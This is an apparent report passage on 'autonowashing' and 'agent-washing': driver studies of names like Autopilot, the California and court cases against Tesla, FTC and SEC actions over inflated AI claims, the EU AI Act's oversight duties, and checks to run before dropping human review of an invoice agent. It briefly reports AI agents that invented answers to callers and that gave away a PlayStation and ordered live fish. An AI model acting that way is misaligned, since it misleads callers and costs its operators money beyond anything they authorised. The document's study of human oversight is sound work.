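Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with machines, coined "autonowashing" in *Autonowashing* (2020) to describe the gap between how companies present a vehicle's automation and what the system can do. Dixon argues that marketing and media descriptions affect what people think a system can do, and therefore how they use it. For example, a driver who reads that a car "drives itself" may assume that it will brake for a stopped truck, and so look down at a phone. Dixon calls this miscalibrated trust. It arises when drivers wrongly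 think they understand their vehicle, according to TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020).

Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, lists the five signs by which Dixon recognizes autonowashing:

- vague language about what the system can do
- false or unverified claims
- influential people who misuse the system in public
- media that show it working with little or no supervision
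- marketing that hides the need for supervision

Dixon found examples at several companies, but only Tesla showed all five signs. In 2016, Mercedes-Benz ran an advertisement that asked whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself", and withdrew it after complaints.

Tesla's best-known example is a 2016 video that opened with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged the video to show abilities the system didn't have, and that drivers took control several times during filming. Like the report on the invoice pilot described earlier, which left out the clerk's corrections, the video led its audience to credit the machine with what a person and a machine had done together.

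Robertson also points out that a viewer who believes the driver in the video is there only for legal reasons will probably think the warning to watch the road is there for legal reasons too.

### What people believe about "Autopilot"

The most direct test of names alone is a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while using each system (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The names were Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). The interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or describe the systems.

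IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Drivers who heard "Autopilot" were also the most likely to think that each of the other activities in the survey would be safe, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

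Because Teoh assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference. But many people had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot by 2018, so the 48% may partly reflect news coverage. Few of the drivers had used any such system, and owners also get a manual and dashboard warnings. Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature".

The survey also shows that a name can make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers when they took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet no more than 33% of drivers thought it was safe to let go of the wheel while using it, a smaller share than for a system that required their hands on the wheel.

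In a survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 40% of drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves (*What's In A Name?*, 2018). AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* gives the sample as 1,003 US drivers. Without a matching figure for plainer names, the 40% can't show how much of the confusion came from the names.

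### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, ran an on-road study with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. They covered the logos on a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise and gave the same system two names. Half the drivers learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized its abilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials contained the same safety information and nothing false.

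Each person then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The table shows some of the differences between the two groups.

| Measure | "AutonoDrive" | "DriveAssist" |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system can't respond to cars at the sides | 44% | 84% |
| Knew after the drive that it can't respond to cars behind | 69% | 89% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
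| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to take over when the system switched off | 23% | 6% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew they had to pay attention to the road at all times. The AutonoDrive group knew this rule as well as the others, but had a worse idea of when they would need to intervene. They also said they would be more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system. The same problem could arise with an agent if a company's clerks know they must check every payment but don't know which kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong.

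The evidence on behavior is weaker than the evidence on beliefs. The AutonoDrive group was more confident but wasn't breaking any rule, because Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. The researchers analyzed the positions of hands and feet, which don't show whether the drivers were watching the road.

The best measure of supervision was how quickly drivers took over when the system unexpectedly switched off. Singer and Jenness had decided in advance to count anything over four seconds as too slow, and the two groups did not differ significantly by that standard (p = 0.22). The researcher in the car often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which may have hidden a real difference. The gap in the table looks larger at five seconds, but only about ten people in the whole experiment took that long. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which paid for the study,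 reports the five-second difference in a fact sheet of the same title but leaves out the four-second result.

The training method affected takeovers more clearly than the branding did. In each group, drivers had either read a booklet, watched a video, or ridden along while a researcher demonstrated the system. Those who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to take over within four seconds (p = 0.043). A demonstration shows the system working well, so people who judge a product by one may become overconfident, whatever the product is called. Buyers of business software may too, since they usually see a demonstration before they buy.

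Singer and Jenness changed both the name and the emphasis of the materials, so their results can't show how much the name alone contributed. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name oversold the system, yet the group still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may therefore influence people even when they recognize it as misleading. They may be right, but the people who noticed the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the system.

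### Experience can make overconfidence worse

In this experiment, both groups became more confident in the system after the drive, even about things it couldn't do. Among people who had learned about "DriveAssist", the share who thought it would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. It would not have slowed down, but the drive had given them little chance to find that out. This resembles the automation bias described earlier.

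An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, had the opposite result. They gave each of 51 people an accurate, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Over three drives in a simulator, all three groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. The people whose description had overstated the system's abilities ended up trusting it least.

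Singer and Jenness attribute the difference to what the drivers experienced. Their participants had an easy drive on a quiet highway, so they rarely saw the system reach its limits. If this explanation is right, experience corrects the impression a misleading name gives only when the product fails visibly. Many of an invoice agent's failures, such as overpayments, can go unnoticed.

### From beliefs to crashes

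Another simulator experiment came closer to showing that a description can cause crashes. Singer and Jenness report that Körber and colleagues introduced some drivers to a Level 3 system with materials meant to increase trust and others with materials meant to reduce it. The first group spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly when they urgently needed to take over, and crashed more often. However, the researchers changed a whole introduction rather than a name, and the simulator put drivers in no physical danger.

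The evidence from real roads is mainly individual crashes. IIHS lists three fatal ones, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, in which Autopilot was on and the car didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel. Federal investigators cited overreliance on the system as a factor in one fatal crash. Christopher Hart, a member of the board that investigated it, worried that the name might lead drivers to conclude that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". The investigators did not find that the name had caused the crash.

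According to Robertson, Joshua Brown, the driver who died in 2016, had earlier filmed himself demonstrating the limits of Autopilot on hilly, winding roads where it wasn't meant to be used. Brown therefore had much more than the name to judge the system by, and long experience without a crash could have been at least as persuasive as the name.

Since 2021, US carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to the federal road safety regulator. The regulator's first report covered 392 crashes. Eleven caused death or serious injury, and nearly 70% of the 392 involved Teslas. That share doesn't show that Tesla's systems or names were more dangerous, because it isn't adjusted for how many cars each company had on the road or how far people drove with the system on. TNW adds that Tesla may have sold more of these cars because it oversold them. If so, its branding could have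 led to more crashes without making any individual driver less careful.

Even the overall effect of these systems on safety is unclear. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher whose work Robertson describes, found that cars using Autopilot crashed less often largely because people used it on freeways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Lunar's customer ratings, described earlier, probably make its AI look better than it is for a similar reason.

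A name could still matter a great deal even if an experiment finds no effect. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. If a flattering name makes the driver slightly less attentive, so that he corrects only 98 out of 100, the crash rate doubles to once every 50,000 miles. A study of 90 drivers would be very unlikely to detect such a small change in attention.

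The same arithmetic shows why improving a system may not make it safer. Suppose an update cuts the mistakes to one every 5,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and corrects only 95 out of 100. The car still crashes once every 100,000 miles.

The car studies show that a system's name changes what people believe about it, and that descriptions of the system change how confidently they use it. But none of them shows that a system's name has caused crashes on real roads.

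### California's case against "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars, and state law forbids those companies to advertise misleadingly. The DMV therefore didn't have to prove that Tesla's product names had caused a crash. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the case concerned marketing that began in May 2021, mostly on Tesla's website. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and had written that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

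California's DMV filed formal accusations against Tesla in November 2023. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" but kept "Autopilot". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV accepted the judge's finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and violated state law, but reduced the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing license suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name before Tesla could lose its dealer's license for a month.

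By February 17, 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it kept both licenses. The threat to stop its sales in the state worked quickly once the DMV had made a decision, but that decision came more than four years after the disputed marketing began, by which time many drivers had already formed their opinion of Autopilot.

Tesla's main defense is that it tells drivers to supervise the car, both in the manual and on its website, which has said that its vehicles "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous". Like many other carmakers, it considers the driver responsible for what the car does. The warnings do help, since 88 of the 90 drivers in the Cadillac experiment understood the rule. But the experiment also found that accurate safety information doesn't undo the effect of a sales pitch that emphasizes other things.

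### A new name in Europe

In October 2026, Tesla began calling its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, but kept the old name in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla made the change to help win approval across Europe. When the Dutch regulator approved the system in April, it said that a car using the system "is not self-driving".

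The old name presumably still has commercial value, since Tesla typically charges drivers $99 a month for the system and changed the name only where regulators objected to the old one. "Assisted Driving" more accurately describes a product that needs constant supervision.

Comparing American and European drivers would not isolate the effect of the product's different names, because the Dutch regulator said it had approved a more restrictive version than the American one. If European drivers turn out to be more attentive, the reason could be the name, the software, or differences in roads and driving laws.

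### The buyers' lawsuit

California buyers have also sued Tesla over its advertising, though their case depends less on the product's name than on a promise about the cars' hardware. In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "all cars exiting the factory have hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", according to the court order published by FindLaw. The buyers say this was false and persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work as promised. Tesla denies their claims.

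In 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of buyers to sue Tesla as a group. The legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) explains that the hardware claim had appeared on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 until August 2024, and on other pages for part of that time. The judge thought this was enough to treat the buyers as having seen it. She did not accept the same argument for a second claim, that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within a year. Tesla objected that the hardware claim had not appeared on a product label or in a traditional mass advertising campaign.

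On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the decision to let Tesla buyers sue together. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They didn't decide whether Tesla's advertising was false, and the case is still pending. The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to hear it, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

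The ruling shows how hard it is to trace the effect of marketing, even when the words are on record. The buyers had to show only that everyone in the group had seen a statement. Someone who blames a label for a crash or a wrong payment has to show much more, because people can read an exaggerated claim and still supervise the product carefully. A product's name is harder to miss than a sentence on one of its web pages, so in a case about a name alone, it might be easier to show that everyone had seen it.

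### Waymo removed the driver instead

Google found in 2013 that people are bad at supervising a car that drives itself. It let ordinary employees commute in cars with an experimental highway system and filmed them. According to Robertson, one worked on a laptop, another put on makeup, and a third slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph. None of the cars crashed, but Google stopped the test and gave up on systems that need a supervising driver. It worked instead on cars that need no driver, and this project became Waymo.

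These employees hadn't read a misleading advertisement, so their lapses are good evidence that drivers can become less attentive just because a car drives well. A more modest name would probably not have kept the sleeping driver awake. The employees may have thought highly of Google's technology, but so might the customers of any company with a good reputation.

Waymo's passengers don't have to supervise anything, so it matters much less what they think "driverless" means. The cars' crash rate matters more, and Waymo can compare it with that of human drivers. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it is still much better evidence of safety than a name or a demonstration.

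An average over so many miles can hide problems in particular places. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

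By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and didn't yet have a fix for one of them, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The recalls and the freeway ban don't refute the crash comparison, because a company can have a good overall record and still be unready for certain roads. California's response fits this, since it took away the cars' autonomy on freeways but left it in place on city streets. A finance department could similarly let an agent pay routine invoices alone but have people handle any change to a supplier's bank details.

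Waymo's approach of removing the driver isn't automatically safer than Tesla's. No driver can correct a driverless car's mistakes, so a company that removes the driver too early will cause crashes that an attentive person would have prevented. The approach works only if the car is already very reliable, and a company has to show this with the kind of evidence Waymo publishes.

### Is a finance department like a driver?

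Drivers stop watching the road even though they could die. A clerk who approves a wrong payment usually loses nothing, and the money may come from the company or a customer. This suggests that people will supervise business software even less carefully than cars. The difference is only partial, since drivers endanger others too. Robertson mentions a couple who died when a Tesla, allegedly running on Autopilot, ran a red light and hit their car.

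A product's name also affects supervision differently in companies than in cars. The person who believes a car's name is usually the one who has to supervise it, whereas a finance director who believes the label "AI agent" may cut the staff who check invoices. The remaining clerks will then be short of time even if they distrust the marketing. Studies of drivers provide almost no evidence about how one person's belief in a name affects another person's ability to supervise.

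Having several people involved can also protect a company. A driver can decide alone, in a moment, to look at a phone, but a company that wants to drop a review step usually has to involve a manager, an accountant and perhaps an auditor. Any of them could ask for the agent's error rate, though each may assume that someone else has checked it.

"Autopilot" suggests that the machine is in control, while "agent" gives little indication of whether a person has to watch. This may help explain why calling software an agent didn't make buyers trust it more in the experiments described earlier. Words such as "touchless" and "autonomous" are closer to "Autopilot", so the car studies are a better guide to their effects than to those of "agent".

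Cars also have a standard scale, the SAE levels, whereas agents have several competing ones. The SAE levels didn't stop carmakers from choosing misleading names, and Dixon told TNW that the scale's designers never meant it for consumers. Widen and Koopman, two scholars whom Robertson cites, suspect that the industry talks about "Level 2 plus" to sell advanced systems while avoiding the stricter rules for higher levels and keeping drivers responsible for crashes.

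A standard scale of driving automation makes contradictions easier to spot. In 2020, Musk said that Tesla was "very close to level 5 autonomy". Six months later, a Tesla lawyer told California's regulators that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both Level 2 systems. Contradictions in agent marketing are harder to spot because "agentic" and "human in the loop" have no fixed meaning.

A car can also check whether its driver is paying attention. Super Cruise did this with a camera, while Tesla, as of 2020, used a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel. Dixon considered that sensor inadequate, partly because people can fall asleep with their hands on the wheel. A payment system could similarly flag a clerk who approves an invoice every three seconds. Such checks work whatever the product is called, so they may improve safety more than a better name would.

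California could threaten Tesla's licenses, but vendors don't need a license to sell an invoice agent, so a company that buys an oversold one has to rely on its contract and on general laws against deceptive advertising. Even with its licensing power, the DMV took about two years to get from its accusations to a decision, and a software vendor might replace the model in its product several times in that period.

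## What the law does about overstated autonomy

In the United States, a vendor that oversells an invoice agent can break consumer protection law if the claim misleads buyers, and securities law if it misleads investors. The European Union (EU) has also created a duty to keep some AI systems under human oversight, but it doesn't apply yet.

### Misleading buyers and misleading investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A false claim counts as deceptive if it matters to a buyer's decision. Falsely calling an invoice agent "touchless" would probably qualify, because a finance department pays for the agent to save its clerks' time. The FTC also protects small businesses, and it doesn't have to show that any of them dismissed a clerk because of the claim.

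Securities law protects people who invest in the vendor. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act prohibits anyone selling securities from obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would consider important. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes other statements misleading. A company can break this rule through carelessness, without intending to deceive anyone.

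The two laws can apply separately. If the invoice vendor tells its customers that a clerk must approve each payment but tells investors that the product needs no people, it has deceived only the investors.

### Are agent claims easier to test?

Debevoise argues that claims about agents are legally riskier than general claims about AI because outsiders can test them. A regulator can compare the claim that an agent "handles onboarding" with what the software does, how often it fails and how much of the work people do, whereas the claim that a model "assists with analysis" is hard to disprove. In the earlier invoice pilot, a regulator could see from the records that a clerk had corrected 300 of 900 invoices, so the claim that the agent "handles invoices" would look doubtful.

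The argument is sound for anyone who can see the records, but the vendor usually controls them. The word "handles" also doesn't specify how much of the work the agent must finish alone. If specific claims are the risky ones, a cautious vendor may instead use a vague word such as "agentic", which gives buyers even less information.

Debevoise's advice to companies would prevent some overstated claims of autonomy. It recommends that they define "agent" internally before using the word in public, and keep test results and deployment records to support their reliability claims. Companies shouldn't advertise an agent as executing tasks autonomously if it needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company.

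### People doing the software's work

Nate, a start-up founded in 2018, offered a shopping app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention" except in some unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand.

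Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, so an investor with access could have checked the claim. Saniger allegedly restricted access, calling the data a trade secret. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has brought a parallel civil case, alleges that he also had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete test purchases (Holland & Knight, 2025). The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) reports that he raised over $42 million.

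In June 2022, a news article questioned Nate's use of AI. Saniger then allegedly said the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few purposes, such as payment risk and labeling data, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The phrase suggests a few people supervising software, but if the allegations are true, people did nearly all the work.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at a listed company. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The first version of Presto's own technology only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. They still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version, which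 Presto began testing in June 2023.

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. An order counted as free of intervention if the restaurant's own staff hadn't stepped in, even if remote workers had handled it. In December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto reported an average rate of 85% for its own technology. So at most of those restaurants, staff stepped in on about 15 of every 100 orders, while remote workers handled all 100. One executive had warned colleagues in January 2023 that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

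Elsayed classifies this kind of claim as overstated autonomy, and gives the example of a company that advertises a service as fully autonomous and 99% accurate when it has a human in the loop. Such a product isn't necessarily unsafe while people are still checking its work, and Presto's customers got more human checking than they had been told about. But a buyer may judge the software by results that people produced, and then supervise it too little once the vendor removes those people.

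### Claims about performance

Air AI sold software that was supposed to hold phone conversations and replace sales representatives. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's claims that the software "requires zero management" and could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". According to the complaint, the software often couldn't place a call, schedule an appointment or record an email address, and customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask.

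One customer spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. The agent read out parts of the script it wasn't supposed to say, hung up on people and invented answers to questions the script didn't cover. The customer decided not to show it to the building company. Because the customer tested the product before relying on it, the exaggerated claims wasted time and money but didn't lead to unsupervised calls with the building company's customers.

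The Air AI case is a poor test of the law on agent-washing because most of the complaint concerns other promises. The company charged up to $100,000 for a license to resell its software, told buyers they could earn millions and guaranteed refunds that it rarely paid. The FTC also accused it of misrepresenting how its services performed, but might not have sued over that alone. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* counts it as the agency's third AI-washing case under the Trump administration.

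The FTC's case against DoNotPay dealt more directly with what a product could do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC, promised that customers could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

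The order requires DoNotPay to have "competent and reliable evidence" before it makes claims about legal services, according to the FTC's letters to commenters. This resembles the standard for premature autonomy, which also depends on what a company knew when it acted. However, the order covers only what DoNotPay says about its service. The FTC declined a commenter's request to make the company warn customers about possible errors and explain how its AI works.

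### What the cases have cost

| Case | Latest status |
|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Final order approved in January 2025: it must pay $193,000, notify subscribers from 2021 to 2023, and have evidence before claiming to perform like a lawyer |
| Presto | January 2025 order to stop breaking securities law, with no fine |
| Air AI | Settlement announced in March 2026: an $18 million judgment, mostly suspended, with $50,000 to pay and a ban on selling business opportunities. It takes effect once a judge signs it |
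| Nate's founder | Pleaded not guilty in December 2025. The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5, 2026 |

The FTC suspended most of Air AI's judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay. According to the complaint, they had taken about $19 million from customers, so the remaining $50,000 returns about a quarter of a cent per dollar. The SEC likewise considered Presto's poor finances when it settled with the company. Customers of a failing start-up may therefore recover almost nothing, even if they prove that its claims were false.

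Individuals can face much harsher penalties than companies. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Quinn Emanuel also describes the case of Kubient, an advertising company whose former chief executive received a year and a day in prison after making false claims about AI software for detecting advertising fraud. Investors can also sue, and they filed seven class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

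Saniger's case is the first about AI disclosures to head for trial, according to Quinn Emanuel. Companies have usually settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the courts haven't yet decided how far a vendor can exaggerate before it breaks the law. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). A verdict might still clarify little about agents, because if Nate's automation rate was near zero, its claims of automation would be false under any definition of an agent.

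In all four cases, the agencies objected to concrete claims about human work, performance or earnings, and no case depended on whether the product deserved the name "agent". A vendor that calls its chatbot an agent and promises nothing more specific is much harder to sue. The same is true of a vendor whose real agent pays the wrong amount on one invoice in twenty, if the vendor has only called it "reliable".

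### Europe's duty to allow human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates how certain systems work, whatever their vendors say about them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively while it is in use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The company that provides the system must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for its customers to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

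- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it safely

Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor and stop a system, but it doesn't require them to approve each action. An agent at Feng and colleagues' observer level might therefore comply if its users could watch it closely and stop it in time, though it is doubtful that they could for many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the article assumes people can follow what a system is doing as it happens and can halt or undo it.

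An automatic off switch, for example, works only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish, and few people would have thought to list either action as a trigger. Undoing an action also requires a safe state to return to. If the invoice agent has paid a fraudster, stopping it prevents further payments but doesn't recover the money.

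Article 15 of the Act could help buyers more directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that many tasks for agents, such as dividing limited housing aid between applicants, have no single correct answer. But a supplier's invoice usually does have a correct amount, and a company needs the error rate for a break-even calculation. The invoice agent's vendor would probably not have to publish an error rate, though, because accounts payable isn't a high-risk use.

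### Which systems count as high-risk

White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* describes two categories of high-risk system. The first covers safety components in products, or other systems that fall under EU product safety law. The second covers systems used in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk even if it uses the same AI model as one that pays invoices.

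Agents are awkward to classify because a single product can have both harmless and high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the rules just by describing a harmless intended use. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would make this harder. They would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms wouldn't be enough if the other documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Vendors would then have a legal reason not to market a product as an agent that can do any office task.

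The customer can also become responsible. A company that buys an invoice agent and repurposes it to screen job applicants counts as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. The original vendor must then help the company comply, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out adapting the product for high-risk uses.

### What the customer has to do

The Act is less clear about whether a company must use the oversight measures that come with a system. Gardhouse and colleagues write that providers have to design for oversight and explain how to carry it out, but deployers, the organizations that use the systems, don't have to put those measures into practice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers must take steps to follow the system's instructions for use, and must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence,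 training, authority and support. They remain free to organize their own resources.

This reading may be too pessimistic. If the instructions require a recruiter to examine every rejected application, a company that skips this step isn't following them. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, also describes Article 14 as creating "operational duties for deployers". But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. The Act as they describe it also sets no minimum time per case, so a company could assign one well-trained recruiter more applications than anyone could read.

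### The delay until 2027 and 2028

These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. In June, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced that they would instead apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission gives lifts and toys as examples of such products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change law in July.

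One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Article 14 gives no method for testing whether people can oversee a system "effectively", and VDE expects a forthcoming standard, EN 18229-1, to turn the article into engineering measures. It makes sense to finish the standard before enforcing the duty, but for another year a company can deploy an agent that screens applicants without having to meet Article 14.

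### What neither kind of law prevents

Suppose the invoice firm described earlier stops checking payments because it misunderstood its vendor's truthful claim of 99.9% accuracy. The FTC might argue that the figure misleads buyers, much as the SEC objected to Presto's "non-intervention" rate. But the FTC would be acting against the vendor, and the firm wouldn't have to make its clerks check payments again. Paying suppliers isn't among the EU's high-risk uses either, so the firm could lose $22,000 a month without breaking any of the rules described here.

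A vendor can also make a false claim of autonomy true by removing the people. Presto later introduced a version of its system that takes orders without remote workers, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. The software can still ask a restaurant employee for help, but Presto changed its confidence settings so that the software continues for longer on its own. Gee Lefevre, the interim chief executive, said this version performed better than the one with human support. Presto may have been right to make the change, since a wrong drive-through order is easy to fix. Nothing suggests that the SEC's investigation caused it. But laws about false statements would also allow a vendor to remove the people from a system that handles payments, as long as it described the product accurately.

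There is a good argument for leaving most decisions about human checks to companies. A firm that pays the wrong amount usually bears the loss, and a general duty to keep human checks would also require firms to keep checks that catch almost no errors. The argument is much weaker when the mistake harms someone else, such as a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects. People harmed this way may be able to sue under contract or negligence law, but only after the harm and only if they discover what caused it.

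What a company tells investors can limit its freedom to stop human review. If it says that people review its agent's payments and then moves those people to other work, the statement becomes misleading. Debevoise warns that hiding an agent's dependence on human review can also create liability. Both rules give companies a reason to be honest about whether people review the agent's work, but a company that stops reviewing payments still complies if it tells its investors.

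## Tests to pass before a review step is removed

Since the law rarely makes a company keep checking an agent's work, the company needs its own rule for when to stop. The invoice firm described earlier believed its agent got 0.1% of invoices wrong, but the true rate was 2%. With better records, the firm could have found the true rate and still safely dropped most of its checks.

### Finding out what the product does

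A vendor might advertise "an autonomous agent that handles invoices from receipt to payment, learns how your team works and keeps a human in the loop". A buyer who asks Shelly Palmer's four questions, which Rijo reports, will see how little they can learn from this description.

| Question | What the advertisement tells the buyer | What the vendor might answer when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the steps? | Probably the software | The AI model plans how to settle disputes; a fixed script pays invoices that match |
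| Who approves the actions? | A person may approve payments, or only hear about them | A clerk approves payments above $5,000 |
| Does it learn? | Yes, somehow | It stores clerks' corrections and consults them later |
| Whom does it work for? | Nothing | The vendor earns $1 for each invoice settled without a person, and sets the confidence threshold |

The fixed script and the AI model will make different kinds of mistakes, so the firm should count each one's separately during testing. Nobody approves payments under $5,000, so the firm has to add a temporary check before it can measure mistakes in those payments. An agent that learns will have changed by the time the test ends. Because the vendor earns more when fewer cases reach a clerk, the firm should control the confidence threshold itself.

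Debevoise recommends internal definitions that distinguish at least automation, generative assistance, "tool-using copilots" and genuinely agentic systems. The advice is for companies describing their own AI, but it would help buyers too. If a buyer's finance and risk departments use the same four categories, a salesperson can't describe the product as an agent to one and an assistant to the other. This product belongs in two categories, because its payment script is automation and the part that handles disputes is an agent.

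### Running the agent beside the clerks

The firm next needs a record of what the agent would have done without help. For each invoice, it should log the type of invoice, what the agent proposed, what the clerk changed and what any mistake would have cost. It should also log any unnecessary questions the agent asked, since an agent that refers everything to a clerk makes few mistakes but saves little work.

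Mitchell and colleagues suggest "pre-commitment", in which reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, so that they don't simply agree with it. This takes longer than an ordinary check because the clerk has to process the whole invoice, but the firm could do it for a few hundred invoices and check the rest normally. If the clerk's decision differs from the agent's, a second clerk can judge which was right.

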